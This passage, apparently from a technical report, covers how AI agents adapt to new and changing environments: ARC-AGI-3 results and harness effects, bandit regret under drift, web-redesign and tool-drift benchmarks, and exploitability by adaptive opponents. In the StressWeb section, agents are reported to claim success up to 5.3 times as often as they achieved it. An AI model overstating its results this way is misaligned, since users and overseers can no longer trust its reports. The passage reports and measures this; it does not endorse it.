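If an agent's regret stays below a bound δ for every shift in a large set, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The approximation becomes exact as δ falls to zero.

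A booking agent's choice of fares illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose that a flexible ticket saves a traveller 200 euros if the trip is disrupted and costs 50 euros extra if it isn't. The flexible ticket is the better choice when the chance of disruption exceeds 20%. Now let somebody cause disruption deliberately on a share *q* of trips, and raise *q* until the agent switches to flexible tickets. If it switches at *q* = 10%, then

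0.1 + 0.9*p* = 0.2,

so the agent behaves as if the ordinary chance of disruption, *p*, is about 11%. The same test with forced snow would reveal how much the agent expects snow to raise that chance. Long taxi queues may accompany disruption, but creating one artificially shouldn't change the agent's choice. An agent that relied on the correlation would buy the wrong tickets under that shift, and its regret would rise.

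The theorem makes three demanding assumptions. First, the set of shifts has to include interventions on the relevant variables and mixtures of these interventions. Second, some of the shifts have to change which decision is best. Third, the agent's decision must not influence the variables that determine its payoff. Buying a flexible ticket doesn't cause a strike, so the example meets the third assumption, but an agent that navigates a site changes the next page with every action. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of what web agents do.

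It also doesn't require the causal model to be in the weights before release, since an agent could work one out from its history as it acts. An agent that does well under only a few shifts may not need a causal model, which is consistent with the agents that learned to shop without attending to the request.

### AdA, a trained explorer

In 2023, DeepMind showed that meta-reinforcement learning could work at large scale. Bauer and colleagues trained AdA ("adaptive agent") in a successor to the XLand world and credited its success to three factors.

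- A vast range of tasks whose rules differed. A rule might make two objects vanish when they came close together and put others in their place, and the designers could hide it from the agent. The system allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.
- A large transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can look back over earlier steps. A recurrent network, which compresses its past into one running summary, could not adapt in this world.
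- A curriculum that adjusted to the agent's ability, as in the original XLand. One version judged each task by how far the agent still fell short in its last trial, after it had had a chance to learn.

AdA saw only the view from its own position and had 10 to 40 seconds per trial. The team tested it on 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules were absent from the training set. They scored it relative to a version of AdA trained further on those tasks, with 1 meaning equal performance. AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of tasks in its first trial and on 72% by the thirteenth, with no change to its weights. It had trained with at most six trials per task, but it kept learning beyond that number.

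AdA improved most on the tasks where it started badly. Its 20th-percentile score across tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61. An agent trained with only one trial per task did as well as AdA on the first trial, so learning to adapt had not reduced AdA's initial skill.

The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to people. AdA and the human players improved over repeated trials at a similar pace.

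Unlike the original XLand agents, AdA faced changes in the rules themselves, which makes it one of the clearest early exceptions to a strict reading of premise 3. But the designers wrote all the rules in one small language, and the controls and general look of the world stayed the same. AdA learned to work out which rules of a known form applied. A website, however, can differ from earlier ones in ways that no such language covers.

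### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how well general-purpose models adapt. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio and made 135 environments by hand. Each is a turn-based puzzle game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, can click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the controls do or how to win.

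The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and anything resembling existing games, so that a player could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It deliberately made the private games harder and different in kind.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

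The score measures how quickly a player learns. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the person. Twice as many actions as the person earn 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. The number *h* is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. Only actions in the game count, which means that a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

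When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

Critics blamed the scoring. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, one of them argued that the foundation had designed the method to produce low numbers, and a main complaint was the squared penalty. The square can have only a limited effect, because the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so *h*/*a* is at least 1/5 on any level the agent completes. Without the square, Opus 4.6 could have scored at most five times as much, or 2.5%. Even if the test had ignored efficiency and counted only completed levels, its score could have risen to at most 12.5%, because the models were failing to finish levels.

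### How the spring models failed

The foundation then studied 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but never used that to work out how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint. It never concluded that it should rotate the container before dipping it to reproduce the target pattern.

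Models also mistook the games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that theory. Broad pretraining hurt performance here because it supplied familiar rules that were wrong for the game.

Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

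The two models had somewhat different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it after the evidence had turned against it, much like the policy that keeps clicking the most likely place for "save". GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it, and went on to guess that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize used coding agents to compare the recordings with a written solution to each game, and people checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run that encouraged it to explain itself, so it may have behaved differently in the scored run.

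### What the model could remember

In July, OpenAI put much of the blame on the foundation's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model still received its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

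OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games, below the 100% that people tend to infer from the foundation's claim.

Chollet accepted part of the objection. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, he considers general settings that any customer can use fair, but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. His reason, in eWeek's account, is that such scaffolding holds the human intelligence and the model merely carries it out. (One hand-built harness did wonders on some games and nothing for others.)

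Scores were already rising under the foundation's own harness. GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8% on the private games in early July, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories.

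| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights do not change. At maximum effort, the score rose by 36 points because the model received more of its own history, as one would expect if the adaptation takes place in the input. Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in under two months.

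With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even after learning to solve the games. It now thinks leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

Astra's notes to itself suggest how it did this. For each game, it developed a shorthand for where objects were, what each control did, and what to do next, as in "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". These notes are close to what Richens and Everitt mean by a causal model, although their theorem doesn't cover games in which the player's moves change the board. The spring models had also noticed how moves changed the board, but Astra combined these effects into rules and used the rules to plan.

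However, the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### The current scores

Several models now do nearly as well. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November, gives one score per model or family. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-harness results from the foundation's 4 December announcement.

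| Model | Listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Gemini 4 Carbon has a listed score of 99.1%. Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with just over 80%. Other developers' models score far lower. The foundation lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. Yet both score about 78% or less on the previous benchmark in the series and about 90% or more on the one before that, so skill at static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at exploring.

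### Chollet's reading and what remains unclear

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a late 2025 conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he argued that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalization. *ARC-AGI-3*, which credits him as benchmark designer, goes further, arguing that reasoning models remain limited to fields that their training covers well and where they can check their answers, and that human reasoning has no such limit.

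The autumn scores count against the broader view, because the new models solved the private games with little domain knowledge to draw on. The scores don't refute the claim about pretraining, since these models also went through reinforcement learning.

A defender of that view could reply that developers trained their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour code, which its instructions never mentioned. Keeping games private prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but not from training on similar games. Remote Labor Index scores are ambiguous in the same way, because a higher score can come from less unfamiliar work or from more skill at unfamiliar work. The private games differ in kind from the public ones, which makes pure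 imitation less likely, but outsiders can't be sure without knowing what the developers trained on.

Even a model that had played thousands of puzzle games would have to discover the rules of each private one, as AdA did in its own world. Premise 3 would then be true only if "resembles its training" included any environment whose rules an agent can discover using methods it has practised. That definition could cover many websites, and the gap between a frozen policy and an adaptive one would be much smaller than the premise suggests.

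ARC Prize calls Astra's result a milestone but says it does not amount to general intelligence, because the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and goals that never change. A player can also undo a move or restart a level, and sees the consequences of each action on the next screen. On the ferry company's site, however, a wrong click may buy a non-refundable ticket, and the traveller may learn only at the port that no cabin was booked. The company can also redesign the site between the outward and return bookings, so that the rules the agent worked out, and perhaps wrote down, no longer apply.

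## Environments that change after training

Suppose an agent books one ferry crossing in March and another in June, and the company moves cabin selection to a new page in between. This change in how the website works makes the agent's environment nonstationary.

An environment is nonstationary if it changes over time, whether or not the agent has seen it before. For example, a ferry site that alternates between a summer and a winter layout is nonstationary even if the agent trained on both, while one that has kept the same rules for ten years is stationary even if the agent has never visited it.

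Random results don't imply change either. If the payment page always fails to load on 5% of attempts, the same click has different results on different days, but the probabilities stay fixed. If the company then moves to a cheaper server and the failure rate rises to 35%, the conditions have changed. A single failure could happen at either rate, but three or more failures in ten attempts would happen about 1% of the time at the old rate and 74% at the new one. An agent may therefore need many attempts to tell a change from bad luck.

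### Four kinds of change

Changes to a site differ in how they affect an agent that expects the old version.

| What changes | Example on the ferry site | Likely result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The search button becomes a magnifying-glass icon | It can't find the button |
| Workflow | Cabin selection moves to a page after payment | It looks for cabins too early and gives up on them |
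| Available actions | The company retires its programming interface for refunds | Its request returns an error |
| Right answer | The cheapest fare stops including a bag, so another fare becomes the better buy | It buys the wrong fare and receives a normal confirmation |

A retired action is the easiest change for an agent to notice, because the site rejects the request, while a change in the right answer is the hardest, because every step still works. One redesign can combine several kinds of change. If the new search icon opens a text box that used to be always visible, both the appearance and the workflow have changed.

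### Whether training can cover the changes

Suppose a site has six designs and may switch between them before each step, with a fixed probability *q*(*m*′ | *m*) of going from design *m* to design *m*′. The rules for getting around the site then keep changing. But if the design counts as part of the state, the combined rule is

*T*((*s*′, *m*′) | (*s*, *m*), *a*) = *T*ₘ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *q*(*m*′ | *m*),

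and this never changes. The environment has become stationary, with a part that the agent has to infer from the page. An agent that trained on all six designs only has to recognize the current one.

Whether an environment counts as nonstationary therefore depends partly on what its description includes. If an agent is trained on a range of changes, later changes will be familiar if they come from the same range and follow the same pattern. A seventh site design may be unfamiliar, as may a company's switch from yearly to weekly redesigns.

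### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

There is a mathematical limit on how well any agent can keep up with unpredictable change. This limit is usually studied in a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among *K* options and learns only the reward of the one it chose. For example, an agent might choose among *K* ferry companies for each of *T* bookings, where *T* is now the number of rounds.

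Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the expected reward μₜ,ₖ of each option *k* change from round to round, within the range 0 to 1. Dynamic regret is the agent's total loss compared with an oracle that always picks the best option of the moment:

dynamic regret = Σₜ ( maxₖ μₜ,ₖ − 𝔼[μₜ of the option the agent chose] ).

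An older measure compares the agent with the single best option in hindsight. That is a weak standard when the best option keeps changing, because an agent can match the best fixed option and still do badly.

The variation budget *V* limits the total amount of change:

Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁,ₖ − μₜ,ₖ| ≤ *V*.

If one company's expected reward drops from 0.7 to 0.2 and the others stay the same, the drop uses 0.5 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year. Besbes and colleagues proved that every policy's worst-case dynamic regret is at least a constant times (*KV*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3). They also found a policy that achieves this rate, apart from a factor that grows slowly with *K*.

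For a fixed number of options, the average loss per round is therefore proportional to (*V*/*T*)^(1/3). With 1,000 rounds and constants ignored, this gives 0.1 for *V* = 1 and 0.32 for *V* = 32. For *V* = 1,000 it gives 1, the whole range of the reward, so there is no useful guarantee. In a stationary bandit, the average loss after 1,000 rounds would be about 0.03 and would keep falling as the agent learned. Because of the cube root, the change per round must fall eightfold to halve the average loss.

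The proof constructs a difficult case by dividing the rounds into blocks of length *B* and making one randomly chosen option better than the rest by ε in each block. If ε is about 1/√*B*, the block ends before the agent can reliably identify the better option. The agent then loses about ε*B* = √*B* per block, or *T*/√*B* over all *T*/*B* blocks. The changes use about ε*T*/*B* = *T*/*B*^(3/2) of the budget. Setting this equal to the full budget *V* gives *B* = (*T*/*V*)^(2/3) and a total loss of *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3). For *T* = 1,000 and *V* = 1, the blocks last 100 rounds and the best option is better by only 0.1.

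This limit applies to any policy that acts on its past observations, whether its weights are frozen or updated. In a changing environment, old observations also become less reliable. Using more of them reduces the effect of chance but increases the risk of relying on outdated information. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that an agent can reach the best possible rate by periodically starting afresh, using only a recent window of observations, or gradually giving old ones less weight. Similarly, a booking agent with a saved note about how the site worked in March has to decide how much to rely on it in June.

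The variation budget can exaggerate the difficulty, because rewards can change while the best choice stays the same. This happens if every ferry company raises its fares each week but the same one remains cheapest. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) presents a method whose regret depends instead on *S*, the number of times the best option changes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is √(*KT*(*S* + 1)). With two companies and 1,000 bookings, the average loss per booking is 0.04 if the best company never changes and 0.14 if it changes nine times.

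Dynamic regret can also be an unfair standard. Suppose two ferry companies are each independently punctual on a random half of days, and nobody can predict which. An oracle that knew each day's outcome would find a punctual ferry on 75% of days, while any real agent would find one on only 50%. The agent's regret would grow by 0.25 a day forever, although the odds never change and no agent could do better. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) gives a similar example, in which even an optimal agent incurs regret of about 0.1 per round on a nearly stationary bandit, and calls for a definition that clearly separates stationary from non-stationary bandits.

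A real website usually gives an agent more information than a bandit does. It may display a notice that cabins are now on the next page, and that sentence can replace hundreds of trials. The mathematical limit is most relevant to unannounced changes that show up only in the results.

### TimeWarp's six versions of the web

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested how redesigns affect web agents. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The first five imitate successive periods of web design from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is minimal. The articles and products stay the same across versions, as do the 231 goals, such as counting the sound bars on sale for under 150 dollars. The right answers therefore stay the same, but the appearance and workflow change. For example, the oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and finds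 only exact titles, and the 2025 shop interrupts visitors with pop-up advertisements.

People succeeded on 97.1% of tasks in every version. The agents were small open models, which learned by imitating recorded attempts. To make the recordings, GPT-5 followed plans that people had refined on a single version. These are the success rates, in percent, for Qwen-3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

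| Training | Version 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these sites | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 alone raised the score on that version by one point and roughly halved the score on version 5. The more a design differed from version 1, the worse the model did, at least up to version 5. Training on the first five versions raised the score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. Training on all six raised it to 38.5%, so practice on the sixth version itself still helped considerably.

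On the unseen version, Llama-3.1 8B improved from 0.8% to 26.2%, but the "thinking" variant of Qwen-3 4B, which writes out longer reasoning, slipped from 29.5% to 27.9%. Each version has only about 100 test goals, so the margin of error is several points.

Training on five versions also means training on about five times as many recordings. Ishmam and Marino give a theoretical reason why variety should matter as well. With *k* versions and *M* examples from each, they bound the gap between the training error and the expected error on a new version by the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√(*kM*) and the other to 1/√*k*. Adding recordings of the same version shrinks only the first term, while going from one version to five cuts the second by more than half.

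The constants in this bound are too large for it to predict actual scores. It also assumes that versions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but real redesigns form a sequence, as Ishmam and Marino acknowledge. Their other bound drops this assumption and limits the error on a new version to the error on any training version plus a measure of how much the two versions differ. That fits the decline from version 1 to version 5, but nobody can calculate the difference for a design that doesn't exist yet.

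Agents that work from images were more sensitive to the version. Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 19.4% and 27.5% when given a text outline of each page, but between 2.6% and 21.4% when given screenshots with numbered labels on the clickable parts. With screenshots, it did worst on the oldest designs. A redesign usually changes the look of a page more than the underlying text. Gemma-3 12B showed a much smaller difference between the two formats, with scores varying across versions by 6.5 points with the text outline and 7.4 with labelled screenshots.

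Ishmam and Marino also counted "flips", goals that an agent achieved on some versions but not on others, and attributed them to differences between the versions. For Qwen-3 4B, the flip rate was 75% before training and 64% after training on all six versions. The rate before training is weak evidence about the effect of redesigns, because an agent with a 20% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the version, would also get mixed results on about 75% of goals over six attempts by luck. The drop is more meaningful, because at the trained model's higher success rate, luck alone would have raised the flip rate to about 94%.

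Adding a version later is harder than training on several together. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, performance on version 6 fell, probably because the later training overwrote some of what the models had learned.

Developers can also train agents on the live web. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in *OpenWebRL*, and their 4-billion-parameter model completed 67.0% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses real sites. This keeps the training current up to the release date, but a frozen model still has to handle later redesigns. Live sites also make progress harder to measure. Yang and colleagues caution that old and new scores on the WebVoyager benchmark may not be comparable because sites have changed since it came out in January 2024.

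### StressWeb and the double click

TimeWarp's agents were small, but *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including leading ones from 2025. It used ten generated websites with 149 tasks, then altered the sites in six ways without changing the tasks. Scores are the percentage of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly.

| Condition | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
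|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered site | 53.9 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Hidden, broken-up or decoy elements in the page code | 49.8 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Elements rotated, resized or moved | 45.8 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without explanation | 26.2 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

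Models' performance fell far more when a click's effect changed slightly than when the page was visibly disordered. On the altered buttons, a single click only selected the item and a double click opened it, but models often repeated the single click. A written instruction on the page recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that the models followed a habit from training rather than the text. Computer science students passed every checkpoint in every condition.

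The 100-step limit probably explains some of the decline. The students needed between 7 and 10 steps on average, but GPT-5.2 used 66 even on the unaltered sites and 96 with the unexplained double click, so it had few steps left for experimenting.

The agents also reported success much more often than they achieved it. The ratio of claimed to real successes reached 5.3 with the altered clicks.

These results may not apply to the best current models. StressWeb tested only models older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3, where the main challenge is also working out what an unfamiliar control does.

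In both benchmarks, a site's rules stay the same throughout an attempt, and the agent has no memory of an earlier version. The benchmarks therefore test how well learned behavior transfers to a different site, but not whether an agent notices changes to a familiar site.

### Tools that change or disappear

Many agents call tools through programming interfaces instead of clicking on pages. A common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server offers a model a set of tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly these servers change. Over three months of weekly checks on a large collection of remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Between the first and latest versions of 515 published servers, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%.

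The team then had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite 123 servers over five rounds. The rewrites imitated the changes that real developers make and kept the original functions working. Another model graded the agents from 1 to 10 on 201 tasks.

| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
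| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

The three models performed almost equally on the unchanged tools, so those results didn't predict how well each would handle the changes. The models still called tools in the correct format, but errors in planning and reasoning rose by about a third. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city and got every train. After an updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked up one code per city and missed the trains from other stations.

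Much of this decline may come from complexity more than from change. The agents received the updated descriptions and had no memory of the old ones. Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, whereas removing one lowered it by 0.13 and pruning parameters raised it slightly. An agent that had only ever used the longer list of tools might have scored just as low.

Liu, Hu and colleagues also tested the three models on 50 older versions of real servers. Scores were 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions. This shows that the version matters outside the simulation too. It does not show that updates harm performance, since the models scored higher with the newer tools.

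Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, also found that extra tools caused most of the performance loss in the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to descriptions and added tools with similar descriptions, without changing what the original tools did. Nearly all the mistakes caused by the extra tools broke the required format, so a simple program could detect them. When the program sent the model a specific error report and asked for a correction, the model recovered 19 of 22 lost tasks on one benchmark and 33 of 45 on another. Merely asking again helped much less.

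An agent's instructions can also be out of date. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models the documentation for one set of tools while the server ran another, with different names, parameters and response formats. The server's error messages indicated when a tool had been replaced. The table gives success rates on the easier questions, in percent.

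| Model | Documentation correct | First set of changes | Second set of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, trained on unchanging tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama3-8B, trained on the first set of changes | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no extra training | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 |

None of the models had trained on the second set of changes. The model trained on the first set had evidently learned to disregard the documentation when it conflicted with the server's responses, and to work out the new format from the error messages. The model trained on unchanging tools scored best when the tools stayed the same and worst when they changed. This supports training on changing environments, as with AdA's hidden rules, and shows how much adaptation depends on the error messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, handled the changes almost as well without such training.

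Written procedures that an agent keeps between sessions can go out of date in the same way. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) sorts the causes into eight types taken from software maintenance and real changelogs, including moved web addresses, retired functions and new login methods. Its benchmark also contains edits that leave the procedure valid, because people would soon ignore warnings that appeared after every harmless edit.

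### Changes that cause no error

The hardest updates to handle change what calls return without making any of them fail. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the SQLite database. After one change, a program that used to print "Priority.HIGH" prints "3". After another, Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so new totals no longer match the ones already stored in a company's accounts.

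To find out how often a wrong repair would pass the checks before release, the team ran every repair that could be built from a fixed set of code fragments. Checks on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one test case based on the release note, the developers' description of the change, cut this to 6.5%. The note helps because it identifies the behaviour that changed, which typical inputs rarely exercise.

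The extra test worked less well on complete programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. It made few mistakes, but 71.3% of its wrong programs that ran without errors passed the typical checks, and 48.1% still passed with the extra test added. A stronger model may therefore make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to catch.

A booking agent would need similar help if a ferry company quietly removed bags from its cheapest fare. A check that compares the reservation with the request would catch the omission only if it covered bags. The company makes such a change for its own reasons and may announce it, whereas pricing software that raises fares because it has detected a booking agent will do so without notice.

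## Environments that contain other adaptive agents

Pricing software that learns from buyers can exploit a booking agent's habits. For example, if booking agents reliably accept the first fare they find, the software can learn to raise that fare.

### Markov games

The standard model of several agents acting in one environment is the Markov game. As *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it, a game has *N* agents, a set of states *S*, and:

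- a set of actions *A*ᵢ for each agent *i*;
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*_N), which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- a reward *r*ᵢ for each agent, which can depend on everybody's actions.

As in self-play, each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies affect its rewards and what happens next.

An agent's best action can change when another agent adapts, even if the environment's rules and the first agent's weights stay the same. Suppose a booking agent can buy now or wait until midnight, when the airline's software may cut the fare by 40 euros. Waiting costs 5 euros on average, because seats sometimes sell out. If the software cuts the fare on half of all nights, waiting saves an average of 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 euros. If the software then learns that many buyers will wait anyway and cuts the fare on only 5% of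 nights, waiting loses an average of 3 euros.

If the software stopped learning, the agent could treat it as part of a stationary environment, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that ordinary single-agent methods would be enough. This holds even if the software reacts to each buyer, as long as its rule for reacting stays fixed and the agent's state description includes whatever the software reacts to. When several agents keep learning at once, the usual proofs that learning converges no longer hold. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that agents that ignore this problem sometimes do well in practice.

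### Why an adaptive opponent is worse than drift

Ordinary drift is independent of an agent's weaknesses. Suppose a booking agent misreads one page layout in 1,000. If the airline changes its layout for unrelated reasons, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the bad one. But if the airline profits from the mistake and its software keeps whatever raises revenue, the software can try layouts until it finds the bad one, then show it to every agent. This raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 100% without access to the agent's weights.

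Let *f*(*x*) be the agent's failure rate in situation *x*. If situations come from a fixed distribution *p*, the overall failure rate is Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*), so failures in rare situations add little to it. An opponent that controls *p* can raise the overall rate to the largest *f*(*x*) it can find. Good-Turing estimates assume a fixed distribution, so they give no guarantee against such an opponent. Dynamic regret is also limited because it takes the sequence of rewards as given, while the agent's choices help determine that sequence when other agents adapt to them.

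Hostile web content is an extreme case, because the people who write it can keep revising it until an agent acts against its user.

### Average scores and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a good average score can hide a weakness. A player chooses rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% of the time each. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1.

| Opponent | Player's average score per round |
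|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 |

A rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock in half of its rounds and paper and scissors in a quarter each, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Against an opponent that always chooses paper, it loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, so it averages −0.25 points per round. Against a fixed population in which 60% of opponents always choose scissors, 30% choose at random and 10% always choose paper, it averages 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = +0.125 points. A perfectly random player would average zero against the same population, so the test ranks the player with the weakness higher. An opponent that counts moves would notice the excess of rock within about 100 rounds and switch to paper.

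Exploitability measures this weakness directly. It is the most that any opponent can gain beyond the value of the game, *v*, which is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

exploitability(π) = max_π′ *u*(π′, π) − *v*.

Here *u*(π′, π) is the opponent's average score when it uses policy π′. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is zero, so this player's exploitability is 0.25.

Testing an agent against the most damaging opponent in a population is better than averaging over the population, but it still misses some of the agent's exploitability. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured the exploitability of a collection of bots on a scale up to 1,000. The most damaging opponent in the collection won 316 points on average, while opponents trained to beat one particular bot won 420.

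Language models are often poor at choosing unpredictably. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six smaller current models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to a model's habits earned between 16% and 56% more than it would have against perfect play. When the models could use a randomizer, the extra gain fell to between −1.5% and 14%.

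### What equilibrium play guarantees

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time.

When there are two players and one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy comes with a strong guarantee. In such a zero-sum game,

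max_π min_π′ *u*(π, π′) = min_π′ max_π *u*(π, π′) = *v*,

where *u* is now the first player's score. The left side is the best score the first player can secure if its opponent knows its policy and replies perfectly. The right side is the lowest score to which the opponent can hold it. Since they are equal, an equilibrium policy secures *v* against every opponent, including one that adapts. A policy with frozen weights can therefore be completely safe in a changing population of opponents, if it is the right policy.

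The guarantee doesn't ensure that the policy wins more than it loses. The random rock-paper-scissors player breaks even against someone who always chooses rock, although always choosing paper would win every round. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained partly against deliberately flawed opponents so that it learns to win more than equilibrium play would. But a policy tuned to exploit one opponent can lose to another, just as always choosing paper loses to scissors.

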